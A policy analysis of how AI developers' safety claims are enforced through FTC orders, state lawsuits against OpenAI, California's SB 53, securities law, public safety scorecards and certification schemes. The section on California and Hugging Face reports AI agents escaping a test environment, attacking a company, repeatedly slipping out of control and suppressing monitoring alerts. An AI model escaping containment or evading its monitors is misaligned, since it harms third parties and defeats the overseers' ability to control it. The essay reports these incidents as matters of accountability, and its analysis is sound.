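Evolv agreed to a court order that prohibits misrepresentations about detection, false alarms and test results, and lets certain school customers cancel their contracts, a remedy that Workado's customers didn't get. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and emphasised that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The BBC had earlier found that Evolv's claim of testing and approval by the British government was also false, and a claim like that can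 be checked with a phone call and no technical knowledge.

The Texas attorney general brought the third case, against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, implying that its summaries almost never contained serious errors or made-up statements. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), such claims led four major Texas hospitals to give the company their patients' data.

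To claim with 95 percent confidence that its severe error rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a tester would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that many. At five minutes per summary, the checking would take clinicians 25,000 hours. Pieces could also change the measured rate by changing what counted as "severe".

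Texas never established the real error rate. The attorney general called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate", and Pieces maintained that it was accurate, denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, according to Healthcare Dive. For five years, Pieces must either explain in its marketing what each such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor's findings to support the claim. It must also disclose known risks to patients. The auditor option comes close to the certificate that buyers of AI need, but Pieces would presumably choose and pay the auditor, creating the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

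### Federal policy since 2024

The FTC began this series of cases in September 2024 with five actions called "Operation AI Comply". *Operation AI Comply 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the agency brought more than a dozen cases associated with AI washing in 2025, and that many of the recent ones concerned claims made to businesses. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use, so a developer could also be liable when another company uses its false safety claims to resell its chatbot.

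The FTC has dropped one of the five original cases. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, and the FTC's 2024 order stopped it from offering that feature. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the order and set it aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation in AI. The case concerned what customers could do with the product, not a false statement by the company, so the reversal does not affect the evidence rule. But it shows that an order meant to last for decades can end within a year when the commissioners change.

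In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend the idea of deception. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC reasons that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, so a developer that secretly steers answers towards other objectives may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discrimination. Clearly disclosing the steering would reduce the risk, and ordinary errors would generally not count as deception. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such steering.

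The proposal rests mostly on an implied promise, and people may disagree about what a chatbot's users reasonably expect. It also treats changes that reduce discrimination as departures from accuracy, although correcting a higher error rate for one group makes answers more accurate. That treatment fits poorly with Ferguson's position in the IntelliVision case, where he called the meaning of bias a matter of philosophical and political dispute. Disclosing hidden objectives would be useful, whatever they are, but a developer that fears accusations of "steering" might weaken a safeguard or say less about it.

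### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

The state cases matter more to frontier developers because they directly challenge safety claims about the largest chatbot. Everything in them about OpenAI's conduct is an allegation, and none of the cases has gone to trial.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main law | Statements attacked | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and reliable | Court orders, penalties, personal liability for Altman |
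| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | Consumer protection laws, in eight separate state courts | ChatGPT is safe and suitable for the young | Stronger safeguards, among others |
| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive trade practices | ChatGPT is reliable and safe | Court orders and penalties |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | OpenAI tests its models under strict control | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits |
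| Oregon | November | Unlawful trade practices | ChatGPT is safe for children | At least $2.035 billion, and an order to stop misrepresenting safety |

Some allegations in the Florida case concern design features that anyone can check. According to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*, the state objects that the free version has no age verification, that children need not link their accounts to a parent's, and that OpenAI tells parents about worrying content only in "limited situations". OpenAI replied that it predicts users' ages and gives a more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain. Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case the court would have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to tell parents that the product is safe.

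OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court in July, arguing that one of the ten counts depended on a federal children's privacy law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The dispute over which court should hear the case took more than two months, and OpenAI was free to keep making the claims during that time. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would stop the alleged misrepresentations and keep OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models.

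The eight October lawsuits argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused it. Arizona relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and also objects to ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's app store, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is a new safety claim, and part of it can be checked. An American court might treat "industry-leading" as puffery, though German prosecutors fined DWS for calling itself a "leader".

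Oregon's officials allege that ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI introduced in August, did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*. A tester with an ordinary account could check this, and the result would help show whether what OpenAI tells parents is true. The state would have to record the dates and settings of its tests, since OpenAI could change the product at any time. Oregon's attorney general said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the lawsuit, so a state can use consumer law against a false claim before anyone there has been harmed. Most of the lawsuits, however, followed deaths or injuries.

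The amounts at stake in state cases are much larger than in the federal cases. New Mexico used similar laws against Meta, the owner of Instagram, and won a jury penalty of $375 million and a further order for $567 million. State penalties per violation are often small, but a court may count many violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million.

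OpenAI's main objection to these lawsuits is that rules should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is partly right, because a court order binds only the defendant. A competitor can keep making the same claim until somebody sues it too. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, but each new case needs its own evidence and lawyers.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

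In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's lawsuit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, had not followed its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

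The escape alone does not show that OpenAI's statements were unsupported, because a carefully tested containment system can still fail. The alleged missed signs and broken internal policies would be stronger evidence, since dated alerts and approvals can show what staff knew when the company made its assurances. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and how serious each loss of control was.

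California has had difficulty getting such records. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and has published technical and independent reports on the incident, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A private rating body that relies on requests alone has little chance of establishing what happened if the attorney general couldn't do so with a subpoena.

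The lawsuit may also lead some developers to disclose less, as Lyon and Maxwell's model would suggest. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

### Bans on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make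 such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. They face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, and only the attorney general can sue. The law does not cover claims about a chatbot's effect on a teenager, which is why the other states rely on consumer protection law.

The ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This resembles the FTC's reasonable basis standard, but courts have not yet decided whether a developer that honestly believed an untested claim acted reasonably. In the earlier example, a false claim brought in $8 million, so a single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the state caught every offender.

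New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has adopted a similar ban on false statements in a law that also requires outside audits.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk for cyberattack under its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work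 independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is about how to read a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. The ambiguity would count against the company under Ferguson's approach to the word "bias", but it may help the company under SB 53, because a statement based on one plausible reading could be reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks. The law would work better if it required them to state in advance which test result triggers which safeguard.

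California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. His November lawsuit concerns a different incident, and its caption cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so a case under it could still include alleged violations of SB 53.

### Investors' claims

Securities law protects investors, but it can apply to the same statements. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC has since made AI misrepresentations a priority, and investors have filed multiple AI-washing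 lawsuits against listed companies in 2026, according to Fleischaker.

These cases mostly concern claims about what AI can do or how much a company uses it. The best precedent for safety claims is the SEC's case against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had found a safety problem with its flight-control software. In 2022, Boeing paid the SEC $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. As in the DWS case, the SEC only had to compare the company's public statement with what the company's own staff had found.

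This route became available against Anthropic's statements to shareholders when its shares began trading in November 2026. If a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contained a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive. "We believe our safeguards are effective" is an opinion, which is harder to challenge. But in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that expressed this belief without having tested the safeguards might therefore be liable, much as it would be under the FTC's rule.

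Investors must still have lost money because of the falsehood, or at least hold shares that fell in value. If nobody exposes a false claim about weapons, the share price doesn't move, so investors are likely to sue only after a scandal. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, and no court has had the chance to rule on such a lawsuit against it.

### Cases outside the United States

Other countries have brought fewer cases. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Italy's competition authority began investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek committed to clearer and more immediate warnings.

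The Italian authority did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong, and did not need to, because nobody disputed that chatbots make things up. The only question was whether users could see a warning about this when they needed it. The authority got a foreign company to change its product in about half a year. But adding a warning is a much easier remedy than removing a claim that a company wants to keep making, and a developer can add one without making its model more accurate.

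## Public scorecards of AI developers

Several private groups grade AI developers on what the companies publish, what journalists report and sometimes how the companies answer a questionnaire. This requires neither legal power nor the developer's consent, so a scorecard can cover a developer that would never hire an auditor. But the graders see little that the developer hasn't chosen to show, though California's attorney general says he also got mostly public information when he subpoenaed OpenAI's records.

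### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The most prominent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator may be a test result (a model's score on a safety benchmark), a document (a whistleblowing policy) or part of a company's record (how it responded to a serious incident). The staff also sent each company 35 questions about matters that developers rarely disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

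Seven academics and policy experts then read the evidence and graded each company in the domains they knew about. They graded against a fixed standard and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
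|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
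| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because the institute evidently rounds down. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain, OpenAI would have reached about that cutoff if two of them had graded it one step higher in that domain. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

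### Does conduct match the messaging?

The reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public in ways that their companies' behaviour does not support. The institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. However, much of the evidence concerns lobbying. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's political conduct, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month.

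A company's opposition to a particular bill is weaker evidence than the SEC had against DWS. The company can sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that the bill is bad, so opposing the bill doesn't make its safety claims false.

The reviewers' complaint about promises to pause is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a promise. They say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to stop development if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. A company that openly revises a promise has not necessarily broken it, but people who relied on the old version may not know that it has been replaced. They would not learn this from the grades either, since Anthropic still has the best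 one for safety frameworks.

Another finding closely resembles the DWS case. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

### Grading the written promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, looks only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each group, criteria the researchers consider more important count for more. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, and a firm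 commitment earns more than a phrase like "we may consider". Scoring firm commitments higher helps offset the incentive that SB 53 gives developers to write vaguely.

For example, one criterion is whether the framework states, at least in words, how much risk the company will accept in each area. A description of a scenario is enough. Meta scored 75 percent, which stands for substantial detail with minor gaps, because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company aims to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

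Another criterion requires companies to state a probability as well as an outcome. Meta scored 10 percent on it because it only expresses a hope that the quantification of risk will improve. Its framework therefore states what Meta wants to prevent but not whether it would accept a 1 percent chance of it. Almost every company scored zero on two further criteria, which cover seeking outside advice on the acceptable level of risk and justifying departures from industry norms. Low scores on these criteria reduce Meta's score for defining its risk tolerance to 22 percent. Meta scored 27 percent for risk analysis as a whole and 21 percent overall, the average of its four group scores (23, 27, 20 and 15).

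Overall scores range from 34 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI down to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score doesn't by itself show negligence. But a framework that combined the best provisions already adopted by any of the 12 companies would score 54 percent, which suggests most of them could do much better now. All 12 scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. OpenAI's right to approve publications would contradict such a promise.

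G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The score may mean that SaferAI advised G42 well or that the framework was written to suit the researchers' criteria, but it doesn't show which.

### Pledges to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company and question, they searched what the company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

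OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions (83 percent), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple only 4. The average score was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the study's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the company scores the study describes.

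These percentages can mislead because some companies got points for a commitment that did not apply to them. Four of the 30 questions cover the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, and the eight companies that made no products for generating them got full marks for it. Those four points equal Apple's entire score.

A zero also doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight was a promise to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, partly because publishing the details could help thieves. So the study cannot show that 11 companies broke their security commitments. It comes closer to showing broken commitments on public reporting, which the companies had promised. Even OpenAI failed two of those seven questions, on its model's limitations and on the uses it is suited to.

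### Disclosure and nothing else

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, measures only what companies disclose. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, including where the training data came from, how much computing power training used, which risks the company tested for and how people use the model. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure, even if the practice it discloses is bad. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

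Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in openness. The researchers replaced many of the questions, made several others stricter, and graded some secretive companies for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would be about 46. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

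No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters for safety claims that quote a benchmark, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without being safer, and outsiders can't tell when this has happened.

### Where the scorecards part

Four large developers appear on all four scorecards. The table gives their order among themselves.

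| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang, Huang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded on | Documents, tests, press reports, survey | Safety frameworks | Published evidence of eight pledges | Disclosures about the main model |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The scorecards rank developers in a similar order, and some of the differences are close to ties. OpenAI scored ahead of Anthropic on the White House pledges by one question, in a study whose scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their answers. The similar order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorecards share material and people. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. Two of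 the pledge study's researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index.

Scores from different scorecards are not comparable, and a score means little unless it is quoted with the standard used. OpenAI has 83 percent on one scorecard, 33 percent on another and a C on a third, mainly because vague pledges are easier to satisfy than standards from the nuclear industry. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found that no company met more than 82 percent of 42 recommended practices.

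Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale but far lower on the AI Safety Index (1.32 against 2.01). Stelling and colleagues score only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threats and how the company will monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The Index's reviewers also considered safety research, outside testing and incidents, where Google DeepMind does better. Their grades for safety frameworks alone are closer, at C against C-. The two groups also read different versions of the frameworks, because both companies revised them.

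A sharper disagreement concerns Meta's protection of children. In the pledge study, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection charities. The researchers awarded the point even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because their rule was to credit constructive steps regardless of what else a company did. The institute's reviewers gave Meta a D- for current harms, and one cited the $375 million jury penalty in New Mexico. The scores differ because the researchers looked for a documented step, while the reviewers looked at what happened to users.

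Three of the scorecards measure disclosure or written promises. The AI Safety Index also measures some conduct, but only about seven of its 37 indicators go beyond the companies' policies and reports: four sets of benchmark scores, and the records on incidents, military work and treatment of whistleblowers. As with ESG ratings, the scorecards disagree mostly because they measure different things under the same name.

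### Missing documents and broken promises

Scorecards are most reliable when they report that a document doesn't exist. If the company had promised to publish it, its absence is also a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a safety framework under the Seoul commitments and had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either. Alibaba and DeepSeek have none either, but they never signed the commitments, so they broke no promise. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

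Mistral told Agence France-Presse, which had asked about its last-place score, that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models. Its objection is fair for an indicator such as protecting safeguards from retraining, which is hard to do once anyone can alter the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored higher, and a company with open models can still publish the safety framework it promised. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting an answer.

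These scorecards don't show whether a safeguard works. The institute acknowledges that it has to take official reports as truthful and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. SaferAI checks whether a company has made a commitment, so a company that promises an outside audit and then picks an incompetent auditor keeps its points. Auditors with access to internal records could use them to check the companies' documents.

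OpenAI's result in July 2026 shows how much a scorecard can miss. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that its experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That domain covers how companies test models for dangerous abilities, but not how securely they run the tests. OpenAI's D+ for existential safety, a domain that includes internal monitoring and control, would have been a better guide. But a reader seeking reassurance about OpenAI's testing would naturally have looked under risk assessment.

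### Campaigners, secret grades and stale results

The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its index and also campaigns about them. Its home page lists the index next to its "Pro-Human AI Declaration" under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A developer could reasonably object that neither indicator shows customers whether its products are safe.

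These two indicators can't change the ranking much, though. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the indicators' domain equally, the two together would move a company's overall score by at most 0.14 (a fifth of 4.3, divided by six). That could change the order at the bottom but would not close the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's choice of domains matters more. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's C+ would become a B-, but the top three would stay in the same order.

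The institute's main answer is that independent reviewers without conflicts of interest grade the companies. The reviewers are independent of the companies, but several are not neutral on policy. One founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and another initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The better answer is that both university studies, which score quite different things, also rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, although the transparency index puts all four in the middle of its field. The campaigning probably makes the institute's grades harsher and its index more concerned with extreme risks, and users can allow for both.

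Keeping individual grades confidential is harder to defend. It presumably lets reviewers be frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field, but readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or were split between high and low grades. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming reviewers. SaferAI publishes a score, a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that thinks it has been misread can point to the exact line.

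Critics can also say that scorecards reward paperwork. The institute's reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit just for signing commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company with sparse documents may score below a careless one that writes well. They reply that a framework is meant to make a company accountable, so its omissions are real defects. This seems right, but a precise written promise is most useful if a regulator later compares it with the company's records, as the SEC did with DWS.

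Results also go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded Anthropic's framework of May 2025 and gave it a joint top score of 50 percent for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that framework with one whose weaker wording on pauses the institute's reviewers criticised. In October 2026, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reported the previous December's transparency scores as news. Those scores described models such as o3 and Claude 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic had since replaced. The AI Safety Index helps by coming out twice a year with largely stable indicators, but a model can still be released and replaced between editions.

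Readers turn a relative grade into an absolute one. Krishan's article on the index, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), began by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", although the company's grade was a C+.

### Have grades changed anything?

The best evidence that a scorecard changed developers' behaviour comes from the 2024 transparency index. Its researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include unpublished facts, and 14 companies submitted one. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company graded in both years disclosed something new. Some set up internal procedures to produce the reports. The disclosures added to public knowledge, for example about the computing power behind several models.

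The gains did not last well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that the team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and graded 13. Only seven of those wrote their own reports, and the team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be because open companies are more willing to take part, or because taking part earns points.

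The AI Safety Index has a similar record. Its survey has brought out some facts, such as OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines in California and the EU are at least as likely as the grade to have prompted the framework. xAI answered earlier surveys but then stopped. Four of the companies that the institute had been grading weakened their promises to pause, which suggests they did not much fear a bad grade.

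Morningstar's globe ratings moved investors' money, but there is no comparable evidence that customers or investors have moved theirs because of an AI developer's grade. There is also no clear case of a developer withdrawing a safety claim because of one. This is unsurprising, because a C for governance doesn't identify which claims a company should withdraw. Zach Stein-Perlman's site AISafetyClaims.org came closer by tracking the safety claims AI companies make. The Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated in September 2025. A scorecard that quoted each claim, set out the evidence for it and recorded when the developer corrected it would be more useful to a state attorney general than another letter grade.

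## Certificates and audit laws for AI developers

The groups that produce the scorecards can read a developer's promises but rarely its internal records. Certifiers and auditors see some of those records, but so far only when a developer has invited them. Illinois will require a yearly audit of the largest developers from January 2028. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI companies and how.

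### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose controls to address them. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave out any of them if it can justify this. It must then audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give a dangerous answer and specifies no test a model must pass.

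A certifier reads the organisation's documents, then visits to see whether staff do what the documents describe. If they do, it issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a shorter check. A developer's procedure might allow it to release a model if hostile testers get dangerous help in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The certifier may find that the developer ran the test, got 4 percent and had the right manager sign the release. That satisfies the procedure, and the certifier doesn't have to ask whether 4 percent is too many. The check is still useful because it compares policy with practice, much as the SEC did with DWS, which would probably have failed such a check in 2019.

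Each certificate also names the services it covers. Amazon's cloud division received one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic received one in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI products. Buyers should check the scope first, because it may not include the product they are buying.

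ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, was published in July 2025, half a year after Anthropic got its certificate. It requires a certifier's staff to know enough about AI to judge what they see, and it governs how much time they should spend on an audit. National accreditors check certifiers against it. The rule on time may prove more useful than the one on knowledge, since Gujarat's auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported.

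Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all certifiers of management systems, a certifier should suspend a certificate if the organisation seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses the regular audits, or asks for a suspension. The organisation must then stop advertising the certificate. A suspension normally lasts at most six months. If the problem remains after that, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Outsiders can find out whether a certificate is valid but usually not why a certifier suspended it.

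### Schemes that examine a product

AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to a product certificate. It covers AI agents that companies sell to other businesses. An accredited auditor examines the company's controls, and outside testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or produce harmful output. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers must repeat their tests at least every quarter.

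Quarterly testing makes labels much more reliable for products that change often. In the earlier example of weekly updates, the strict auditor's label would be right about 62 percent of the time after a quarter without a recheck, and 28 percent after a year.

The company also arranges insurance for certified agents, which gives it a reason to be strict. Unlike a credit rater, a certifier tied to an insurer learns about failures from customers' claims. This arrangement should work for faults that cost a customer money, such as a service agent promising refunds it shouldn't. It does little for people who aren't customers, and a certificate for an agent provides no definite information about the frontier model underneath.

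The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to assess them against its requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The maker then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. For most of these uses, the maker does the whole assessment itself. Officially approved outside bodies, called notified bodies, are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with AI inside products such as medical devices, which often need outside assessment already. Most CE marks on AI will therefore rest on the maker's own assessment, although a false mark is illegal and authorities can order the maker to remove it.

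General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT fall under a separate part of the Act and get no CE mark. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Vietnam requires more, at least on paper. According to the law firm Cooley, high-risk systems there must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

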